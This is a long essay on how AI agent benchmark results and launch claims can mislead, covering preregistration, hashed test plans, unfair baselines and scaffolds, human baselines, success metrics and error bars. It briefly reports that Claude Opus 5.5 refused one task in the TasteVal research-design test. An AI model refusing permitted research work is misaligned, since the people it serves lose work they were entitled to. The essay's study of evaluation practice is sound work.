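Under Vaccaro's template, researchers list every model or prompt they plan to test beforehand and report them all afterwards. They can still change the design during the study if they write the rule in advance, for example that they will move to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable because their tasks and metrics are fixed. Agent benchmarks are more vulnerable than this suggests, because the developer still chooses the scaffold, the budget and the effort setting.

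### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. A drug company cannot see results from patients it hasn't treated, but anyone can run a released model in private, find a setup that gives the desired answer, and then "preregister" that setup. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a solution for studies that use a language model to label data. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a precise definition of which future models qualify, and runs the study on the first qualifying model released.

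Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers took the true share to be zero. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive days in food diaries, where the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a configuration as producing a false result if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

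For the reviews, 17 of 23 false results (74%) did not recur with the next model, nor did 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the study on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, was released six days later, and 6 of the 7 configurations that had produced a false result with the previous model did not produce one with Grok. Waiting for a newer model would not have been enough without the commitment, because four of the six models released after registration still gave a false result under at least one configuration.

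The diary figure is less impressive than it looks because many of the 44 false results may have been luck, which would rarely repeat on any model. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, and would then fall below 53 on the next run about 69% of the time. The protocol still keeps lucky results from being published, but the experiment is weaker evidence of whether deliberately tuned prompts transfer. Both tasks were also simple two-way choices, unlike an agent's long runs.

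Registering the tasks, scaffold and grader before a model's launch lets an outside evaluator show that nobody chose them to suit the model's results. It cannot show this for the model's developer, which can test the model for months before release. The developer's nearest substitute is a set of tasks that its staff have not seen and that someone else holds until the plan is on record.

### Committing to a secret plan

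A developer that doesn't want rivals to read its test plan before launch can publish a **hash** of the plan instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. No publicly known method can practically recover the file from its hash or make a second file with the same hash.

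The developer writes the plan, adds some random characters so that nobody can work out its contents by hashing likely guesses, and publishes the hash with a timestamp from an independent service. After the test, the developer releases the plan, including the random characters. Anyone can then hash the file and check that the result matches the published hash.

PRML combines these steps for AI evaluations. A file records nine fields, including the metric, the threshold and the dataset, and the software hashes the file and obtains the timestamp. PRML's developer, who was raising money for the project, claims only that it "proves the bar was locked first". On Manifund, the developer describes adoption of such tools as close to zero. One survey of 635 benchmarks found that none had the preregistration field filled in.

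A matching hash shows that the plan existed by a certain date, but not whether the developer had already run the test or whether the run followed the plan. PRML's developer says the tool's main technical gap is the missing link between the commitment and the actual run. Readers also need to know whether the timestamp precedes data collection. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, had a registered protocol and lists its deviations from it, which is good practice, but it says only that the timestamp precedes the preprint's release.

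A hash also doesn't reveal whether the developer registered other plans and dropped them. A developer could publish the hashes of eleven plans, each predicting a different score from 70% to 80%, and reveal only the plan whose prediction was correct. A registry would expose this if it showed how many plans each developer had filed and made them all public on a set date. Existing registries offer partial protection. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo.

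### Objections

Carro and colleagues and Vaccaro argue that preregistration allows exploration and only requires evaluators to label it. This matters because much evaluation is exploratory, and testers often make their most important discoveries by accident. A tester who stumbles on an alarming behaviour should report it at once as an exploratory finding, and can register a follow-up test to see how often it occurs. The need for exploration has little force as an objection to preregistering the claims in launch posts, because these posts present "ahead of its rivals" as an established result. Carro and colleagues advise against using their full procedure for purely exploratory work or for routine evaluations with settled methods.

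The pace of AI development is a more serious difficulty. Carro and colleagues concede that their procedure is poorly suited to very short timelines, and a developer may be choosing between several candidate versions until days before release. It can still register the rule for choosing the version, along with a plan that it reuses for each launch and changes only where the product has changed. Most of the work then falls on the first launch. Carro and colleagues also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which reports using preregistration to speed up its evaluations. Researchers who rely on the next-model scheme have to wait for a release, but the median wait from a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have been about ten days.

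Much of a plan contains no trade secrets. A developer reveals little by announcing the number of attempts, the metric, the rival it will compare itself with and the result that would count as failure. It can publish those parts in full and release only a hash of the prompts, the scaffold and any private tasks. If even the model's existence is secret, it can release only a hash of the whole plan or deposit the plan with an outside evaluator. In either case, the developer has to name a date on which the plan will become public whatever the result, because otherwise it could keep its failures hidden.

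## Choosing and reporting the baseline

A developer can register every detail of a test in advance and still be almost sure of a good result if the chosen baseline is weak. Trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another are a well-documented example from medicine.

Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of trials comparing antipsychotics with each other, 33 of which had drug company funding. They masked the drug names and doses in the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials and asked two doctors, who did not know who the sponsors were, which drug came out ahead. In 27 abstracts (90%), the sponsor's drug did. When two manufacturers each paid for trials of the same pair of drugs, the winner usually changed with the sponsor.

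One likely reason is the dose. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses brought more side effects without more benefit. The manufacturer's own trials used 2 to 6 mg, while some competitors' trials allowed 10 or even 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg. Doctors also have to raise the dose of risperidone gradually but can start olanzapine at full strength, so a short trial may end before risperidone has taken full effect. Risperidone had been on sale for over five years when several of its competitors arrived, and researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded patients who had already not responded to it.

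Heres and colleagues stress that most of these biases were subtle and that nobody has shown they changed a result. Unpublished failures and selective wording in the abstracts could also explain part of the 90%. The sponsored trials often had better methods than the independent ones, so good methods elsewhere in a trial do not guarantee a fair comparator.

Each of these choices has a counterpart in agent testing. The dose corresponds to the budget and effort setting, and its gradual increase to the time testers spend adapting prompts and scaffold to a model. The patients for whom risperidone had already failed correspond to tasks that benchmark builders kept because an older model could not solve them. All three can make a rival perform below its best even though every published number is accurate.

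### What each baseline can answer

| Baseline | Question it answers | How a developer can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier model | How much has the product improved? | Run the old model at lower effort or in a worse scaffold |
| A rival's agent | Which agent should a customer buy? | Copy an old score, or run the rival with settings that don't suit it |
| A simpler agent with the same budget | Is the extra complexity worth paying for? | Give the simple agent one cheap attempt |
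| People doing the same task | Can the agent match skilled work? | Recruit people without the right skills, or give them too little time |
| People working without AI | Does the agent help its users? | Ask users how much time they think they saved |

A sound comparison can still mislead if the developer uses it to answer a different question. For instance, an agent that outperforms an expert working alone may not help that expert, because checking its output can take as long as doing the work.

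### A simpler agent with the same budget

Suppose a vendor sells a coding agent in which several copies of a model plan, write and criticise each other's work. It solves 70% of tasks at $4 per task, while a simple agent with one copy of the same model solves 55% at $1. The first agent also costs four times as much per task, so its design may not explain the whole 15-point lead.

To separate the two, the tester lets the simple agent try each task four times, which also costs $4. The agent can run a visible test for each task, while separate hidden tests decide the score. It submits whichever of its four solutions does best on the visible test. The simple agent now solves 71% of tasks, and the complex agent no longer has an advantage.

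If every attempt had an independent 55% chance, at least one of the four would succeed 96% of the time (1 − 0.45⁴). Real tasks differ in difficulty, so retries help less than this. The example's numbers would fit an agent that always solves 45 of 100 tasks, solves another 40 one time in four, and never solves the remaining 15. It averages 55 on a single attempt. With four attempts it finds a correct solution to about 72 tasks, but an imperfect visible test can easily lead it to submit a wrong solution to one of those. If it stopped at the first solution that passed, it would spend only a little over $2 per task.

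The visible test is essential for choosing among the simple agent's attempts. A tester who chose the best one using the hidden tests would be reporting pass@4, which a customer could not reproduce. Some tasks, such as writing a market report, have no visible test. The simple agent then has no easy way to tell which attempt is best, and the complex agent may keep its lead.

This kind of comparison became prominent with Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*. They reran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, alongside simple baselines. One baseline retried up to five times when the code failed the example tests. Another, called "warming", also raised the randomness of the model's output with each retry. A third started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure. The best published agent was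 not significantly more accurate than warming. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new HumanEval agent with any of these baselines.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that evaluators have to control for cost even if they only want to find the cleverest design, because retrying alone can raise accuracy. HumanEval is very easy by current standards, and they acknowledged that planning and self-criticism might help more on harder tasks.

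Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts, giving each system the same total budget of thinking tokens. At 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, the single agent averaged 29% and a pair of debating agents averaged 37%. At 500 tokens, they averaged 39% and 38%. Tran and Kiela report that the single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget above the smallest.

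They also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team's members pass to each other. Because the agents produce M from C, M cannot contain more information about Y than C does (I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)). However, this guarantees that a single agent can match the team only if it reads C perfectly. A real model can lose track of a long or cluttered text, and then a team whose members each handle a small part may do better. The experiments used question answering and models that are now old, so they leave open how current agent teams compare with single agents on long tasks with tools.

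"The same budget" also needs a definition. Tran and Kiela counted only thinking tokens. They found that a single call to Gemini 2.5 tended to produce far less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, while multi-agent designs produced more because they made several calls. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), the budget covers every token that any agent generates, including messages between agents, and the software enforces a ceiling on each run. An earlier study had matched only reasoning tokens, and only on average, at about 4,800 per trial, while its single agent took 7.2 turns and its team took 27.7. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) also counts the tokens agents read, so a message of *m* tokens uses about 2*m* tokens of the budget. Dollars are the most useful unit for a buyer, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, but prices change,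 so the report has to date them.

### Rivals in different scaffolds

Around the start of September 2026, four developers published scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE within a week. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. Marie (2026) traced these scores in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* and found that they did not come from one experiment, so a ranking that puts Meta first and Anthropic well behind may be misleading. Google and Meta had taken their competitors' scores from a public leaderboard, and the Fable score in OpenAI's table matched the one in Anthropic's system card.

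Other rows show how much the conditions can matter. On AutomationBench, another agent benchmark, Anthropic's table gives Claude Opus 5 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6%, while Meta's table gives the same two models 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus leads in both tables, but a reader who took Opus's score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would conclude that Sol was ahead by almost 20 points.

Marie accepts copying a published score if the developer names the source and the conditions match. Copying can even be fairer than rerunning a competitor in an unfamiliar setup. The problem is unequal effort, as when a developer runs the new model at its highest reasoning setting in a carefully tuned scaffold but uses whatever scores are already published for its competitors.

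One remedy is to run every model in a common scaffold. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, used Terminus-2, which gives each model only a command line. It also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, and compared its results with those the developers had published.

| Setup | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common scaffold, run by CAIS | 50.5% | 56.7% |
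| Codex, run by CAIS | 54.7% | not run |
| Developer's own report | 57.7% | 53.4% |

Claude leads by 6.2 points in the common scaffold, and GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 in the developers' reports. With 731 tasks, the margin of error on either lead is about 5 points, so some of the reversal may be due to chance. But GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model, scored 37.4% in the common scaffold and 52.1% in Codex, a scaffold effect too large to be explained by chance.

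A common scaffold can still favor some models over others, but it removes one source of advantage because no developer tuned it for its own model. It suits claims about models. Customers will use each model in the scaffold its maker supplies, so a claim about products should compare models in those scaffolds, with the same limits on cost and time.

The second comparison is easier to manipulate because the developer that runs it knows its own scaffold better than its rival's. Heres and colleagues suggested that a trial's sponsor ask the competitor to recommend a dose for the competing drug, or consult independent experts and name them in the report. An agent developer can likewise ask its rival for settings or use those in the rival's public documentation. When both comparisons are affordable, a report should include both, as ARC Prize did for Astra. If the ranking changes between them, the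 developer can't claim that its model is simply better.

### People as the baseline

Claims of "superhuman" performance predate AI agents. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined such claims about language systems and found that many benchmarks favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair. It concluded that the claims lacked evidence, but that the same faults also made it impossible to show that people were still better. Models have improved greatly since then, but a claim to outperform people still depends on which people took part and under what conditions.

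The time limit alone can determine whether agents or human experts score higher. *K-Bench* (2026) cites RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of AI research tasks, in which agents outscored human experts when both had two hours but fell behind when both had eight, because people gained more from the extra time. A developer could have published either result as a fair comparison with equal budgets.

Human scores may also come from a different experiment. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, takes most of its human baselines from older published studies. It removed deadlines for the agents, and its images for one recognition task are probably easier than the original study's photographs. People would likely score higher on the new images than the baseline suggests, which makes the agents look better by comparison. *CogArena* discloses all this and warns against treating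 the scores as a direct comparison with people.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), where agents build other AI agents for a simulated business user, recruited its own participants. Two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The tested agent scored lower than the better of the two on most tasks. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show how the agent compares with unaided people, because the participants had access to an AI assistant. The agent's score was also the average of three successful builds, so any failed builds would not have lowered it.

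Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) produced one of the most careful recent human baselines for *TasteVal*, which tests how well a model designs experiments in AI research. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks. Experts and models had the same 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor, and the same coding agent ran their experiments. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

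The score is a ratio of computing time. If the expert baseline takes 20 hours to reach a result and the model takes 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline but averaged each model's six runs, which makes the test harder for the models. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so they also recalculated the comparison on the other seven, where it scored 2.25.

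Opus 5.5 and the experts had equal computing time, but an average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert, mostly because of salaries. The model might have done even better with the same money. But the tasks came with quick, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the ratio for the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The 0.54 is also unfair to the model, because the experts had worked with the scoring method available. The evidence supports the claim that Opus 5.5 used computing time more efficiently than strong experts on well-defined problems, but the test didn't include choosing which problems to work on.

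### People with and without AI

To find out whether an agent helps its users, a tester has to compare their work with and without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced developers list 246 tasks from their own open-source projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

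The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who already knew their projects well, and its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates and the measured change in completion time matters more for performance claims. A vendor that surveyed these developers could have accurately reported that they estimated a 20% time saving, even though they had worked more slowly with the tools.

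METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

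The tasks and people most likely to benefit from AI were therefore missing. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures are likely a lower bound on the true benefit and that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026.

Self-reports are not an adequate substitute for a measured baseline. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time per task. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. People may use AI for tasks they wouldn't have considered worth doing by hand, so the time "saved" on those tasks has little value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group,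 possibly because they knew about the first trial.

As AI becomes a normal part of the job, working without it becomes an artificial baseline. Similarly, head-to-head trials of antipsychotics became more important once the newer drugs were standard treatment. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compares two models rather than AI with no AI. Everyone worked on the same assigned task, speeding up a program that trains a model, and was randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task is assigned, participants cannot hold back unsuitable ones. But the result covers a single task and measures the gain from a newer model, so no one should quote it as the gain from using AI.

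### Outdated models and understated claims

Researchers can make the opposite error by testing a weak model and drawing conclusions about AI in general. Suppose a medical team tests a small, free chatbot without web search or extended reasoning and reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The score may be accurate, but doctors may be using far better systems by the time they read the article.

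*Frontier Lag* looked for this pattern in 18,574 academic papers from 2022 to early 2026. It rated models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Yet 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions in terms of "AI" as a whole.

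The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when testing took place, so *Frontier Lag* estimated most dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Teams that record dates may also choose newer models, or the estimated dates may be too late and make the models look more outdated than they were. The audit did not rerun any studies, so it cannot show that a newer model would have changed a given result.

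Such papers can still be useful, because a hospital that uses an older model needs to know how that model performs. But their conclusions are too broad. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on. The audit proposes a checklist, VERSIO-AI, to make reporting such details routine.

Developers can also benefit from claims that understate AI performance. A company that wants its new agent to look like a breakthrough can take its baseline from an academic study in which "AI" scored 30%, even though the model in that study was two years old.

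### What a report has to say about its baseline

A report should describe the baseline in as much detail as the agent and give the date of testing. If the developer copied the baseline's score from another source, the report should name that source and list any differences in conditions. If the developer ran the baseline itself, the report should say who chose the baseline's settings and how much time the developer's staff spent tuning each system. The report should also explain why the developer picked this baseline and list any others it tried.

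McCaslin and colleagues ask testers who use a human baseline to report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Testers should also report every difference between the human and AI tests, and justify any difference in how they summarise the results, such as comparing the best human score with a model's average. Testers without a human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of reference, such as scores from earlier models.

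An outsider also needs the baseline's transcripts to see whether the baseline failed at the task, crashed or ran out of money. Many developers of research agents don't provide that kind of evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

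The vendor in the invented example could meet most of these requirements in a few lines: "Our agent solved 70% of tasks at $4 per task. A single copy of the same model solved 55% at $1, and 71% at $4 when it made four attempts and used the visible tests to choose among them." Few vendors would volunteer the 71% result, so the registered plan has to commit them to the equal-budget comparison before they know the outcome.

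## Choosing the metric and stating its uncertainty

Even with a fair baseline, a developer has to turn hundreds of runs into one number. Several legitimate ways to do this give very different results, so the choice of metric belongs in the registered plan with the primary outcome.

### One attempt, any attempt, every attempt

Let *p* be the chance that an agent solves a particular task on a single attempt. If its attempts are independent, *p* determines all three common success metrics.

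| Metric | Value for one task | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt success (pass@1) | *p* | One attempt succeeds |
| pass@k | 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ | At least one of *k* attempts succeeds |
| pass^k | *p*ᵏ | All *k* attempts succeed |

The benchmark score is the average of these values over all tasks. Two invented agents show how much the average single-attempt score leaves out.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
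|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Always solves half the tasks, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first agent has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of failing five times in a row, and the same chance of succeeding five times in a row. Its customers gain a lot from retrying if they can recognise a correct result. The second agent's customers gain nothing from retrying, but they can learn which tasks to give it. A reader who sees only "50%" cannot tell which of the two agents it describes.

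Testers don't know *p* and have to estimate it from repeated runs. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. For pass@k, it is the share that contain at least one success. With three successes in five runs, three of the ten pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%. Squaring the observed success rate of 60% would give 36%, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

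The right metric depends on what happens to a failed attempt. A programmer with good tests can easily discard failures, so pass@k is informative. An agent that issues refunds without supervision has to succeed every time, so pass^k is the better metric. Someone trying to break an agent's safeguards can also retry, so a low attack success rate on single attempts is weak evidence for a safety claim.

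### Other kinds of reliability

An agent can give the same result every time it repeats a task and still fail when a customer words the request differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics in four groups, drawing on safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means behaving the same way on repeated runs. Robustness means coping with reworded instructions, tool failures and changed data formats. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

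One measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that solves every task half the time scores 0, and one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so a report should give the success rate as well. Using few runs makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because some tasks would come out 4–1 or 5–0 by luck.

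Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Over that period, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

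The models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, however, it got no better at distinguishing solved tasks from failed ones, and users need that distinction to decide which results to check.

A separate reliability metric is useful at an average accuracy of 90%, where pass^5 can be anywhere from 59% to 90% depending on how failures are spread across tasks. Better models could make it unnecessary, since an agent that solves every task 99% of the time has a pass^5 of 95%. The evidence that reliability lags comes from only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and models have improved since mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues chose the weights in their overall score themselves. They left safety out of the score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

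### Ways of narrowing the metric

A developer can raise the published number without improving the agent by changing what the metric counts.

The simplest way to overstate an agent's performance is to report the **best of several attempts**. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes an early coding agent that solved an average of 17.94% of tasks across six runs of SWE-bench Lite, while 32.67% of tasks were solved in at least one run. The paper uses the single-attempt rate as its main result and labels the higher figure pass@6. Without that label, the higher figure would have made the agent look almost twice as good. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Claude Opus and Qwen tied with a best score of 0.80, but Qwen scored 0.10 on another run.

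Developers can also **drop tasks from the denominator**. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, and this raised the models' accuracy. They had a good reason, named the audit and published a comparison with the full set. But the score also rises if a developer drops tasks after seeing which ones its agent failed, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell the two cases apart.

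When judges compare an agent's work with a person's, a developer can count ties as wins. Suppose an agent's reports win 30 of 100 comparisons with experts' reports, tie 25 and lose 45. The developer can accurately say that the agent "matches or beats experts 55% of the time", even though the experts won more often. Publishing the numbers of wins, ties and losses removes the ambiguity.

The **success level** is a less obvious choice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a chosen probability of success. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. Success falls as tasks get longer, so an agent's horizon at 50% is longer than its horizon at 80%. A claim that an agent "handles four-hour tasks" might therefore mean that it fails at half of them.

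### One favourable category

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks the company's researchers give them. The results vary widely by type of work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Tasks | Period | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% (23% in March) |
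| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% (13% in March) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August–18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August–18 October | 25% |

A vendor with these results could truthfully advertise the 79%. The 46% covers only one month and one range of task lengths, so it is not an overall average either.

Press coverage blurred some of these distinctions. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the best category first in its headline, which also mentioned the agents' trouble with core software engineering. Its summary said that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". But the 25% success rate counts only tasks completed without human intervention, so the other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished with some help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026)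 described the 46% correctly in its text, but its image caption, "OpenAI's agents now handle half its long research tasks", presented a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate as a share of all their long tasks.

The Rundown AI also reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. That figure cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 46% because Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and counts work in which Claude completed most of a task under supervision, while OpenAI counts successes among delegated tasks.

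OpenAI's estimates depend partly on another AI system's judgement. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), an earlier report from September, used an "agentic classifier" to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A report should therefore give the number of tasks excluded. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures may not be comparable.

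The doubling from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. For example, suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. A developer can check for this by applying March's mix of tasks to October's success rates.

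### Passed tests and usable work

SWE-bench Verified relies on tests to evaluate code changes. When maintainers of a real project decide whether to accept a change, they also consider whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. They did not know whether a person or an agent had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions.

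The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Dividing the agents' approval rates by 68% allows for this strictness. After the adjustment, the agents' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

The newest agents in the comparison used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since. The agents also couldn't revise their work after a maintainer's comments, as human contributors can, so the comparison doesn't establish that they were incapable of acceptable work. It still gives reason not to infer that an agent resolves 60% of issues because it passes the tests on 60% of tasks. OpenAI warns that tests taken from open-source projects can also be too strict and reject valid solutions.

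### The margin of error

An agent that solves 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%, but it would probably score slightly differently on 500 other tasks of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. For a score *s* on *n* independent tasks, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

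If an agent solves 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. With only 100 tasks, the margin would be 7.8 points. A tester needs four times as many tasks to halve the margin, and adding tasks does not correct for a faulty grader.

The formula understates the standard error if tasks are related. Coding benchmarks often take many tasks from the same project, and an agent that solves one of them is likely to solve the others. Miller recommends grouping related tasks into clusters and including the correlations within each cluster in the calculation. This raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

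Suppose the 500 tasks come from 100 projects, five from each, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.25. The variance doubles (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2), which widens the margin from 3.5 to 5.0 points. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, which is too few for even the clustered formula to be very reliable.

An agent's results also vary between runs, which adds to the uncertainty. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

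Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty from run-to-run variation but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks. Four runs per task halve the variance of the score, but even unlimited runs could cut it by only two-thirds. If the claim concerns only those 500 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the developer can report the run-to-run variation alone.

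An analyst who treats five runs of 500 tasks as 2,500 independent results will also report too small a margin of error. Understated margins seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. A reported margin of 3.5 points should then be between 5.8 and 8.8 points.

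### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, an analyst can subtract one agent's result from the other's on each task and calculate the uncertainty of the average difference. This paired comparison is usually more precise than comparing the two overall scores, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both agents.

In the earlier example, a rival solved 70 of 100 tasks and a new agent solved 66. If both agents solved the same 60 tasks, then the rival alone solved ten, the new agent alone solved six, and both failed the other 24. The paired interval for the rival's lead is then narrower than the unpaired one, and the choice between them matters more with 500 tasks.

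| Tasks (same proportions) | Unpaired interval for the lead | Paired interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9 to +17 | −4 to +12 |
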